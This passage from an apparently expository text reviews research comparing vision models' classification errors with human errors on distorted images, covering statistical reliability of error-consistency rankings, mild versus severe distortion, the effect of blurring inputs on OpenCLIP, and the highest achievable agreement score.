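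3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

People remained clearly more consistent with each other than any model was with them. But every model's interval, including CLIP's, overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues conclude that many of the published differences between models are not statistically reliable.

Even so, the ranking is informative. The models all classified the same images, so some of the random error affects them together, and two models with overlapping intervals can still differ reliably. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88 (Kendall's τ), so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The difference between CLIP and SimCLR is therefore much better supported than the one between CLIP and BiT-M.

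Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, a test with 400 images gave an interval about 0.2 wide, even when accuracy was in a suitable range. Conditions in model-vs-human have 160 to 640 images, so a κ for one kind of noise at one strength is much less certain than the overall average.

### Mild and severe distortion

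An average over all conditions can also hide how a model's errors change as images get harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped the benchmark's conditions by how much they reduce human accuracy. They converted accuracies to logits and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where $\bar{l}$ is the average logit over observers and *s* is its standard deviation on undistorted images. Those images had an average logit of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 75%, the logit is 1.10 and Δ is −3.7. Such a scale makes it possible to compare a blur with a loss of contrast, which have no common unit otherwise.

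The conditions fell into four groups: nearly undistorted, mild, severe, and so extreme that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues compared 31 models on the mild and severe groups. Besides κ, they measured misclassification agreement, which is whether a model and a person chose the same wrong category for images they both got wrong. People often gave the same wrong answers as each other under mild distortion, as if there were a particular mistake to make on each image, but they did so less under severe distortion.

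Language-image models made the most consistently human-like errors across mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than image-only vision transformers under mild distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion, where the image-only transformers' errors were about as human-like as those of language-image models. A ranking based on one level of difficulty may therefore not hold at another. No model's errors agreed with people's nearly as closely as people's errors agreed with each other's.

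The study supports CLIP's high position in the earlier ranking but does not show that captions are the cause. The language-image models were trained on far more images than the convolutional networks and most of the transformers, which used only ImageNet. Architecture also mattered among the language-image models, since the errors of those with convolutional image encoders were more like human errors under mild distortion than under severe distortion. Xu and colleagues did not test image-only contrastive or adversarially trained models, so it is unknown whether the rise in κ with adversarial training holds at every level of difficulty.

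### Blurring the test images

A model's errors can become much more like human errors without any change to its training. Wolff and colleagues blurred the benchmark's images before giving them to OpenCLIP's ViT-H, then compared its answers with those people had given to the original images.

| Model and input | κ with people | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78 |
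| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71 |
| People | 0.43 | 72 |

The increase of 0.09 from blurring is larger than the effect of the strongest adversarial training. Blurring or shrinking the images raised κ for almost all the models tested, not just CLIP, but beyond a certain point more blur lowered it again.

The experiment began as a test of a claim about training objectives. In 2023, Priyank Jaini and colleagues reported that when Imagen, a text-to-image generator, was used as a classifier, its errors were more human-like than any earlier model's. One proposed explanation was that Imagen is trained to produce images instead of telling classes apart. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. OpenCLIP has no generative objective, and with the same shrinking its errors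 are more human-like than Imagen's. A generative objective is therefore not necessary for errors this human-like, though it could still contribute to Imagen's.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the improvement to human eyesight. The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing filter out fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, as it did in the experiments, whereas a model receives every pixel. When the researchers filtered the images according to published measurements of human sensitivity to contrast, κ reached 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. This supports their explanation well, because that filter was not fitted to the benchmark's answers. A filter fitted to those answers reached 0.38, but the fitting used all the test images, so part of the small extra gain may be overfitting.

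This could also help test why adversarial training makes errors more human. If it does so because these networks ignore fine detail, blurring should help an ordinary ResNet-50 more than an adversarially trained one and narrow the gap between them.

### How human could a model's errors be?

A model's κ with humans could exceed the human average of 0.43. Suppose several people all fail on the same 20 of 100 images, and each also makes ten mistakes that nobody else makes. Any two of them have a κ of 0.52. A model that fails only on the 20 shared images has a κ of 0.74 with each person, because it adds no errors of its own.

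Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible score for the real answers. For a model with accuracy *p* and a person with accuracy *q*, who are both right on a share *r* of the images,

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

When the model's accuracy is fixed, κ depends only on *r*, so κ is highest for a model that is correct on the images people most often get right, with some adjustment for differences between observers. Repeating this calculation for every possible accuracy gives the highest possible κ at each one. Over the whole benchmark, this limit peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

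Blurred OpenCLIP is therefore still far from the limit. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be necessary, because a model that outperforms people must be using information that they don't use. Whatever the training objective, making a model more accurate than people will eventually make its errors less human by this measure.
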